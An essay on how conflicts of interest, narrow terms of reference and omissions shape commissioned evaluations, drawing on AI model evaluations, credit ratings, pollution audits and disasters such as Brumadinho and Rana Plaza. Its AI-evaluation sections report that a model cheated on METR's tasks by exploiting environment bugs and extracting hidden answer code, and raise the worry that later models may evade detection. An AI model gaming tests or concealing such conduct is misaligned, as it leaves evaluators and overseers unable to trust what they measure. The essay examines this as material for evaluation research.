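# Conflicts of interest, narrow scopes and omitted hazards in commissioned independent evaluations

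## What a commissioned evaluation is and how its findings are produced

A commissioned evaluation is an assessment by an outside body, arranged by the party being assessed or by someone else with a stake in the result. Companies commission them for their accounts, food producers for their factories, and builders for the materials they use. AI developers have commissioned them for their models since about 2023. The party that arranges the work is the commissioner, and the outside body is the evaluator, whether it is known in its field as an auditor, certifier, assessor or reviewer. The commissioner need not pay the evaluator. Its influence comes from setting the terms: what the evaluator examines, how much it may see, how long it has and what it may publish. Both parties tend to call the result independent, which is usually accurate about who did the work but doesn't indicate who set the terms.

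### One evaluation from contract to report

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of organisations. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published its evaluation of the model the same day (METR, 2026). METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR had access to the final model, a "railfree" variant that lacks the trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the model's raw chain of thought (the working text it produces before answering). OpenAI also gave METR its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

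METR ran its own suite of software tasks to estimate Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sol cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted these runs. Counting them as failures, as METR usually does, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

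METR published all three figures but considered none of them robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks. METR tested the model's capabilities more than its alignment, meaning whether its behaviour follows its developers' intentions, because it thought capability was the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models.

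According to METR, OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions or tone, and both sides informally understood that OpenAI was checking for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight". The case is a good starting point because METR was unusually open about these conditions.

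### The stages at which a finding can change

Decisions can change a commissioned evaluation's findings at eight stages: choice of evaluator, payment, terms of reference, choice of test, access to data, time allowed, review of the draft, and publication.

The commissioner has the most influence before the work starts. It chooses the evaluator and sometimes the individuals who do the work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes an agreement under which OpenAI must approve each member of staff Transluce sends. The commissioner may pay a fee, cover costs or provide something in kind. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation but does take model access and tokens (the units in which developers meter use). The terms of reference set out in writing what the evaluation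 covers, the criteria it uses and what it excludes. Transluce's pilot covers OpenAI's own alignment tests, so it should not be expected to find problems with, for example, the physical security of a data centre.

Choosing a test during the work includes choosing how to score it, and in Sol's case the scoring rule alone moved the estimate from 11 hours to more than 270. Access can stay under negotiation throughout. Transluce may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The time allowed can also be cut after it is agreed. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological capabilities of models, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's model Astra, reduced its scope, and then got four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, puts the time often needed at 20 business days or more.

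The commissioner may then check the draft for errors, trade secrets, or sentences it dislikes. If the contract allows redaction for one of these reasons, it can be hard to prevent redactions made for the others. Publication is a separate decision. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot in the summer of 2026 in which two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI. They agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

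A hazard has to get through all eight stages to reach the reader, so a commissioner who controls just one stage can stop it (a later section expresses this as a probability). Evaluators also make some of the narrowing choices themselves. In the Sol evaluation, METR itself decided to put capability ahead of alignment.

### False statements, favourable readings and silence

These decisions can leave a report wrong, slanted or incomplete. The simplest case is a false statement. If METR had written that it detected no cheating by Sol, for example, anyone with the transcripts could have shown that the statement was false.

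A favourable reading of the results need not include any false statements. All three time horizons follow correctly from the same runs, and a report that gave only the 11.3-hour figure would have been accurate and consistent with METR's standard method. Which figure is favourable depends on what the commissioner wants. A developer arguing that its model is safe would prefer the lowest, while its sales staff might prefer the highest.

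A report can also mislead readers by omitting a hazard. When SecureBio assessed pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it found that they refused or redirected dangerous biological questions fairly reliably. It added that it had not systematically tested whether users could get round the safeguards, so it was unsure how they would hold up against a highly motivated user. Without that caveat, the rest of the report would still be true, but readers couldn't tell whether the safeguards had withstood a serious attack or never faced one.

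An omitted hazard is harder to notice than a wrong result or a wrong interpretation. Someone who doubts a result can repeat the test, and someone who doubts an interpretation can redo the analysis if the evaluator published enough data. To notice an omission, a reader needs a list of the hazards that a full evaluation would have covered, and the people best placed to draw one up mostly work for the commissioner or the evaluator. The reader also cannot tell from the report whether the terms of reference excluded the hazard, time ran out, the test missed it, or the commissioner struck the passage. The commissioner's review of the draft is unlikely to help, because a commissioner has a strong reason to contest a damaging sentence and little reason to request a missing one, even if it privately wants to know about its own faults.

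With AI models, the model itself is a further cause. METR took some reassurance from Sol's overt cheating and concealment because OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

### Kinds of evaluation

In a first-party evaluation, the maker tests its own product. In a second-party evaluation, someone with a direct interest in the product, typically a customer, checks the supplier. In a third-party evaluation, the evaluator is neither maker nor customer. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), an account of an expert workshop, describes third-party evaluations as independent of company interests and contrasts them with evaluations by firms that "write their own tests and they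 grade themselves".

That description fits some third-party evaluations better than others. METR lists 15 reports on its model evaluations and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer, which gave the developer a chance to set terms. The other three, marked "No company involvement", all cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

Evaluations also differ in what the evaluator does. An audit against a standard compares a product or a company's procedures with written requirements, so it does not cover hazards that were unforeseen when the standard was written. In an open-ended search, the evaluator asks what could go wrong and chooses how to investigate. For example, three SecureBio biologists spent about 22 hours in free conversation with the GPT-5.5 versions, in addition to using fixed question sets. The problems such a search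 finds are informative, but what it misses depends heavily on the searchers' skill and hours.

An evaluator can also review evidence that someone else produced. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research calls this "evidence analysis" and distinguishes it from "fact generation". He complains that widely cited papers on AI auditing conflate the two, although they seem to need quite different skills. He suspects that third parties should generate only a small share of the facts that matter to a risk assessment, and that the company should report the rest. If he is right, much outside scrutiny of AI will consist of judging arguments based on the commissioner's own data.

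The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, sorts third-party assessments by their function for the developer:

- Confirmation checks the developer's own work. The assessor may re-run tests, examine whether they measure what they claim to measure, or trace the reasoning from results to a conclusion about safety.
- Robustness assessments test the same safety claims by other methods, including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards.
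- Supplementation lends the developer expertise or extra hands, and has less to do with evaluating its claims.

OpenAI's programme of November 2026 has examples of each. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which is confirmation. Apollo Research will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this, which is closer to robustness. Goodfire will analyse models during training, with OpenAI's researchers as its "primary audience", which is largely supplementation. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

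The functions support different conclusions. A review of test designs cannot catch mistakes that arise only when someone runs the tests, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, and a reviewer who works from documents alone is poorly placed to discover new routes of attack. Such a reviewer can catch bad reasoning, such as "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence", which the Forum lists as a common flaw. The Forum also noted a lack of technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities, so an audit in the strict sense has had little to measure those capabilities against. The Forum allows "sufficiently independent" internal staff to carry out open-ended assessments, so calling work an open-ended assessment does not show that an outsider did it.

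### The AI evaluators and the system card

Five organisations appear repeatedly below. METR measures how far AI systems can work autonomously and reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Redwood Research studies the risk that humans lose control of AI and, according to Shlegeris, depends little on official relationships with developers. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that investigates model behaviour and builds tools for doing so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. It also belongs to an international network that has completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators (AISI, 2026).

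Accenture, a consulting firm, entered the field more recently. In September 2026, it and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to what NPR called the field's first embedded evaluation partnership, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer. Later sections also discuss Faculty, a British AI company that Accenture agreed to buy in early 2026.

Readers often meet these evaluators' findings second-hand in a system card, the document in which a developer reports the tests of a model at release. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, gives OpenAI's own classification of the model's dangers and its judgement that the safeguards are sufficient. Because the developer writes the card, it also chooses how much of an outsider's work to include. SecureBio therefore publishes its own reports alongside the card, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. *Audit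 Cards* (2025) proposes a template for evaluation reports that covers how the evaluator was selected and paid, its conflicts of interest, its access and time, and the review arrangements, which is most of what a reader would need to check the stages above.

### What a conflict of interest does and does not show

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain or lose depending on what it reports. The conflict comes from the arrangement, which a reader can often see in the contract or the accounts, and does not show that anyone was dishonest. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's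 tools. Some ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

An evaluator with such ties can still publish unfavourable findings. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR relied on non-public material from Anthropic and originally concluded that the argument did not adequately support the claim. One critical review does not prove that the incentives are harmless, though. If they changed one close judgement in ten, most reports would be unaffected and the influence could not be detected from any single report. Detecting it would require comparing many similar evaluations done under different arrangements, and so far auditing,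 credit rating and medicine offer far more of those than AI does.

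## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator that reports a serious fault may lose the client. If it plays the fault down it may keep the client, but someone could later find out. Economic models of auditors and rating agencies usually compare these two expected losses. Suppose the commissioner's future business is worth B to the evaluator, which expects to keep it with probability r₀ after a favourable report and r₁ after an adverse one. Shading a report means softening or leaving out a finding to suit the commissioner. Let p be the chance that someone exposes the shading, and L what exposure would cost the evaluator. Shading pays when

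(r₀ − r₁) × B > p × L

In an invented example, a client's future business is worth 10 times the evaluator's fee for one evaluation. An adverse report cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%, so reporting honestly costs the evaluator 3 fees in expected business. Softening the report avoids that loss, but being caught would cost 40 fees. Softening is therefore profitable on average only if the chance of being caught is below 7.5%. The expected loss from being caught is 2 fees at a 5% chance and 8 fees at a 20% chance.

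If the commissioner also buys consulting work worth another 30 fees from the same firm, with the same renewal odds, an adverse report costs the firm an expected 12 fees. Shading the report is then profitable even when the chance of exposure is 20%.

Omissions are probably less likely to be exposed than false numbers. After a bond defaults or a dam fails, people know that the hazard existed, but they still have to show that the evaluator knew about it or should have. The evaluator can often reply that the hazard fell outside its terms of reference, or that any competent test would have missed it.

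The condition can also mislead because it treats the evaluator as a single decision-maker. The person who signs the report may have a bonus or promotion that depends on one client, and may bear only a small part of the firm's loss if the report turns out to be wrong.

### Shopping for a clean report

A commissioner can get a clean report even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three honest evaluators would each miss a certain hazard with probability 0.3, independently of one another. All three find it with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, so a commissioner that hires all three and publishes only the report it prefers can publish a clean one with probability of about 0.66. If it had to publish all three, readers would see only clean reports with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. Choosing which report to publish can therefore make false reassurance about 24 times as likely, even though the evaluators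 are equally skilled and honest in both cases.

The calculation above holds only if evaluators miss hazards independently, and evaluators that use the same tests will tend to miss the same hazards. If their misses coincided completely, both probabilities would be 0.3, and neither the commissioner nor the reader would gain anything from the second and third reports. Real evaluators presumably fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap.

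Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled this problem for credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. In their model, the agencies report honestly and the issuer of the debt publishes the most favourable rating. Honest ratings differ more for complex assets, so the most favourable one overstates the asset's quality by more. AI models are similarly hard to rate. METR alone could defend three very different time horizons for Sol, so several honest evaluators could easily disagree widely.

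*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models shading and shopping together. Each agency weighs the fee for a good rating against the expected damage to its reputation if the investment fails, which is essentially the condition above. Issuers buy only the ratings they like, and some investors take ratings at face value. In the model, competition between agencies can make the market less efficient, because a second agency gives the issuer another chance of a good rating. Agencies are also more likely to inflate ratings in booms and when more investors are trusting. So adding evaluators to a field may not help if commissioners can still choose which reports readers see.

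Defenders of commissioned audits reply that evaluators mainly sell credibility, so a firm with hundreds of clients should lose far more from being exposed as biased toward one client than that client is worth. Some evidence supports this. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied American companies in financial distress and found no significant link between the fees an auditor earned and its willingness to warn that a company might not survive. They argued that reputation and the threat of lawsuits outweighed the gain from pleasing the client.

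I think this is a good argument where failures come to light quickly and clients want a credible auditor.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a great deal to lose if failures in its audit of the energy company Enron were exposed, but that risk did not protect the audit. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. This was a tiny share of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a major client of its Houston office. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal.

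### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who chooses and pays the evaluator comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its heavily polluting plants have had to submit yearly audits of their air and water pollution. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who sent the report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules limited a firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator bar auditors who filed false reports. Even so, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), while an honest audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

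Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 eligible plants, which they picked at random. The new arrangement ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year. This covered the work and left a modest profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
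- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this could happen. Those auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant with the pollution limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without standing out. The 29% may not hold exactly for all plants, because the researchers deliberately favoured plants whose auditors also worked under the new system.

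Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems, so better auditors do not explain the fall. Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. An accurate report put these plants at the greatest risk, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

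The experiment cannot show which part caused the effect, because every plant in the new system received all of them. Each part acts on a different term of the condition for shading. Random assignment stops a plant from dismissing an auditor it dislikes, which brings the renewal term close to zero. Back-checks raise the chance of exposure, and a better fee gives the auditor more to lose.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Back-checks alone would be weak if plants could still seek out lenient auditors, and higher pay alone would leave room for bribes. They found some evidence that the accuracy payments had a separate effect, but that evidence did not come from random assignment. A reformer who copied only the central pool would therefore not know what result to expect.

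Pollution readings also suit this kind of reform unusually well, because a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the two numbers. But much of what AI evaluators report is judgement, such as whether a developer's evidence supports its claim that a model poses little risk, and a second team's disagreement would not prove the first team wrong.

### Who pays for credit ratings

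Credit ratings allow a comparison across many similar cases, because some agencies charge the company that issues a bond while others charge the investors who might buy it. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines Standard & Poor's (S&P) switch from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974, four years after Moody's began charging issuers. While S&P still charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's did to the same bonds. After it switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was stronger, which were those likely to bring higher fees and those of lower credit quality.

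Ratings increased only where S&P had more to gain, and general harshness when investors paid would not explain that pattern. S&P may still have been too harsh then, so the higher ratings were not necessarily worse.

A similar comparison by Strobl and Xia used recent ratings from S&P, which by then charged issuers, and Egan-Jones, which charges investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider when S&P plausibly had more business at stake, for example when a company had a lot of short-term debt and would soon need to borrow again. Strobl and Xia found no sign that bond prices reflected these differences. If investors do not notice inflated ratings, they cannot punish the agency for them, which weakens the argument that concern for reputation keeps agencies from inflating ratings.

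A commercial role can also affect judgments within a single agency. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who compared two teams at one agency that judged complex debt securities. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

None of these studies assigned the payer at random, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat experiment. But they suggest that payment can affect even established firms with strong reputations to lose. The effect also seems to be selective, so a check on a random sample of S&P's ratings might have found little wrong.

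### Bias that the evaluator does not notice

The condition for shading describes someone who knows the truth and decides whether to report it. *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether a conflict of interest also changes what people believe. Participants received the same information about a company for sale, and some played auditors for the buyer or the seller. They gave a public valuation and a private one, and were rewarded if the private one was accurate. The auditors' private valuations still favoured the side they worked for, so they apparently believed their biased estimates.

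In an earlier article, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described a similar exercise with professional auditors. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounting than those who imagined working for an outside investor. Imagining a client was enough to shift their judgments, but the exercise involved no real client or money, so it does not measure how large the bias is in practice.

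If much of the problem is unconscious, penalties for dishonesty will do less than the condition implies, because an evaluator that believes its own report does not expect anyone to expose it. Better incentives did change reporting a great deal in Gujarat, but much of the misreporting there seems to have been fabrication by auditors who had not taken the readings. Incentives might have less effect on a careful evaluator who sincerely gives a familiar client the benefit of the doubt.

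AI evaluations offer many opportunities for that kind of error. Evaluators have to decide whether a strange transcript shows deception or confusion, whether a failed run reflects the model or a broken test, and whether a gap in the evidence belongs in the summary or in an appendix. These decisions can each be defensible and still tend to go the same way.

### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam that held mining waste collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable in 2018 under a contract with the mine's owner, Vale. In a May 2018 email that investigators later obtained, a TÜV SÜD engineer wrote that he doubted the dam would pass and expected Vale to press the firm on whether it would sign the stability declaration.

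Another engineering firm, Tractebel, had declined to sign a stability declaration for the dam. According to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale took the work away from Tractebel and gave it to TÜV SÜD. In January 2020 the prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

The prosecutors' account shows how little one honest refusal achieves when the commissioner can replace the evaluator, since Vale needed only one signature. The refusal was good evidence about the dam, but the people living below the dam could not learn of the refusal from the certificate that Vale eventually obtained. One disaster cannot show how often certifiers give way, and people investigated this certificate so thoroughly only because the dam failed.

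### How money reaches AI evaluators

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that AI developers have a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide to choose from. There are even fewer developers for evaluators to choose from, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Evaluators also need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, so an evaluator that loses one of these companies could lose a large share of its most important work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

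METR refuses payment, so it has no fees to lose, but it could still lose valuable access. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR uses the access and tokens it gets from developers for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The developers therefore support part of METR's general work, though the page does not put a value on that support. A developer could withdraw it without cancelling a contract or giving a reason.

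Donations pay for the rest. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. An organisation with that much money does not need a developer's fee and can probably buy a good deal of computing power if necessary, but it still cannot buy access to an unreleased model if the developer is unwilling.

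Donors can also have ties to AI companies. Some critics doubt that METR is independent, since it has links to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. One of these critics is David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI. METR responds that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses concerns about direct payment better than concerns about investors.

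In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count computing credits as giving an evaluator only partial control over its resources, because the provider can withdraw them at its discretion. By contrast, an evaluator controls a philanthropic grant for as long as it lasts. Among the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, those that designed their own tests but lacked control over funding, computing and model access were at most partially independent.

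This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the study's definition of independence includes the ability to keep testing without anyone else's approval. A project that relies on someone else's resources will tend to score badly by definition. The study does not measure whether such projects reported fewer faults.

OpenAI takes a different approach from METR's and offers payment to every outside assessor. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some accept direct payment or credits for its models, while others decline because of their own policies. OpenAI does not name the assessors in each group. Its reason for the policy, that the field needs stable funding, is sensible, and a rule against payment would favour evaluators with rich donors.

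OpenAI adds that no payment ever depends on the results, which rules out a larger fee for a favourable report. But in the invented case at the start of this section, the fee was also the same whatever the evaluator found, and the pressure came entirely from the prospect of the next contract. OpenAI still chooses its assessors, whereas in Gujarat auditors received a flat fee and were assigned at random, so the plant did not control the next contract.

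Readers may also find it hard to learn what an assessor was paid. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with the policy list the agreement's terms as confidential information. An assessor under such a contract would generally need OpenAI's consent to disclose its fee, unless another part of the contract makes an exception.

### Accenture's contract with Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture, which has a large commercial stake in Anthropic's products, as a paid evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will do the main part of the work. It will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. This investment is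 not Accenture's fee, but Anthropic is also funding Accenture's work directly.

The two companies were already close. Under a partnership announced the previous December (Anthropic, 2025), they set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Accenture as the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

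This resembles the invented case in which the client also buys consulting, but Accenture makes money from other companies too, by helping them adopt Claude. A damaging report could reduce that business even if Anthropic welcomed the criticism, so no promise by Anthropic to respect Accenture's independence would remove this part of the conflict.

Accenture also has incentives to evaluate fairly. It is a very large company with many clients outside AI, so it has more to lose from a discredited report than a small evaluator does, and it depends less on evaluation fees. It also benefits from knowing about faults in software that its own staff use. How these interests balance depends partly on whether the people at Faculty answer to managers who sell Claude. NPR reported that the companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict, and that Accenture referred NPR to those releases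 when asked about it.

Anthropic does not present direct payment as the ideal. It said there was no settled system for funding such work and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". For now, it is discussing elements of embedded evaluation with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter that proposed minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. One condition was that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic seems hard to reconcile with that. The signatories also opposed payment that depends on findings, and nothing Anthropic has announced suggests that Accenture's payment does.

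### Selling data, owning shares and changing jobs

Some organisations that measure AI models also sell developers material for building or testing them. Scale AI publishes rankings of models and sells training data to the companies that make them. In 2025 Meta, itself a developer, paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale. A customer might take its data contracts elsewhere after a poor ranking, and Meta, as part-owner, has an interest in how its competitors score.

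A related issue arose with FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions, though Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's support until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a striking score on the test. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Readers could not take OpenAI's involvement into account until it was disclosed, although this does not show that the score was wrong.

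Investors also put pressure on evaluators. CNBC reported that Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 that year. Such investment could let an evaluator turn down a difficult client, but investors also expect growth, and developers are obvious customers.

An evaluator's staff can have conflicts of interest that do not appear in its accounts. Someone who leaves a developer for an evaluator may keep shares in the developer, and these could become much easier to sell if the company goes public. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was planning to go public in November 2026. One evaluation would rarely have much effect on a company's value, but a severe one just before a share sale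 might.

Shares have also come with conditions on speech. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company and expected to lose his equity. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the press reported it. There is no public count of how many employees of evaluators hold shares in developers.

People also move between AI developers and evaluators, in both directions. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, spent three years at OpenAI before leaving in 2022. She told TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, so her history could suggest a bias against the company as easily as one in its favour. According to NPR, METR shares a research centre with staff from some AI developers, and it has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs "required skills and potential bias".

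A future job may influence an evaluator more than a past one. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Before moving, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to those of other agencies. The study found no such inflation in their ratings of other companies.

People also move from evaluators to developers in AI. Tomek Korbak was at AISI and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research when they co-wrote a paper on monitoring models' reasoning in 2025, and both later worked at OpenAI. Their case does not fit the usual worry that evaluators become too friendly with developers. OpenAI dismissed them in the autumn of 2026, and both told CNBC they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive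 information.

### The effect on AI findings

There seems to be no study that measures how payment, free access or personal ties affect the findings of AI evaluations. The evidence is mostly individual reports, some of which count against the fear that evaluators who are critical of a developer will lose access. After METR's critical review of May 2026, Anthropic still gave it what METR called "unprecedented access to internal data" from mid-August to late October. METR then concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" in its AI development.

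METR may not be typical of evaluators, however. It is the best known and has its own donors, and a developer that dropped it would attract attention. A small firm that relies on one developer's fees would have less protection. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described such a firm's worry to CNBC: "Is my business going to dry up?" Outsiders cannot tell how often developers drop evaluators, because developers do not have to announce it.

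Comparing METR's own reports does not settle the matter either. The reports it wrote without company involvement cover different models from those it wrote in partnership with companies, and the partnerships usually gave it more access. Any difference in tone could come from the models, the access or METR's relationship with the company.

The small number of evaluations also makes bias hard to detect. Suppose ties to developers had an effect as large as the one in Gujarat, raising the rate of false clean reports from 6% to 29%. By the usual statistical conventions, a study would need about 40 independent reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and someone would have to back-check every report. METR's 15 reports are far too few, and detecting a smaller effect, such as one changed judgement in ten, would require several times as many reports in each group.

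## Terms of reference: which hazards are examined

An honest evaluator with secure funding can still give a favorable report on something dangerous if the terms of reference leave out the danger, because the evaluator answers only the question in the contract.

Terms of reference narrow an evaluation in five main ways. They can list only certain hazards, limit the evaluation to one part of the system, fix the version or setting tested, have the evaluator check written criteria instead of judging safety, or have the evaluator accept some of the commissioner's statements without checking them. Many evaluations combine several of these. Some narrowing is unavoidable because no evaluation can cover everything. Lawmakers or standards bodies, rather than the commissioner, sometimes write the terms.

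### A closed list of hazards

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Most of them worked in the clothing factories on its upper floors. The owner had added storeys without proper permission, and the factories ran heavy generators inside. Large cracks had appeared the day before. A bank on a lower floor sent its staff home, but factory managers ordered their workers back in.

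Auditors had inspected at least two of these factories under the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a scheme that European retailers use to check their suppliers. These social audits covered wages, hours, child labour and some safety matters such as fire precautions, but did not include an engineer's assessment of the structure, which the scheme left to the local authorities that issued building permits.

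Another certification company, Bureau Veritas, had audited a Rana Plaza factory for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. Survivors and relatives sued both companies in Ontario, where a court dismissed the claim in 2017. The judge noted that Loblaw had hired Bureau Veritas for a limited social audit that did not include a structural inspection. A short list of hazards can therefore suit both parties, since the commissioner pays for less work and the evaluator takes on less liability.

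An omitted hazard is harder to notice when the list of hazards examined includes similar ones. A reader who sees that an auditor checked a building's fire exits may well assume that someone also checked whether it was structurally sound.

### A boundary around part of the system

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants' recorded video interviews. Its critics objected most to its facial analysis, which used applicants' expressions in the scoring. In January 2021 HireVue announced the results of an audit it had commissioned from ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. According to HireVue, the audit showed that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

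ORCAA examined one use of HireVue's software, a ready-made assessment for applicants at the start of their careers. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution wrote that the audit did not support a general conclusion about HireVue's products. It covered neither the facial analysis nor the predictions of employees' performance, which were the features that had drawn criticism. HireVue announced at about the same time that it had stopped using facial analysis. That made the exclusion more defensible for future customers, but the audit did not show whether the older software had been fair to the people it had already rejected.

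AI evaluators have usually examined only the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend just as much on the procedures, controls and norms around it. An evaluator who sees only the model cannot tell whether the developer's monitoring covers every place where the model runs, or what staff do when it raises an alert.

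### A fixed version or setting

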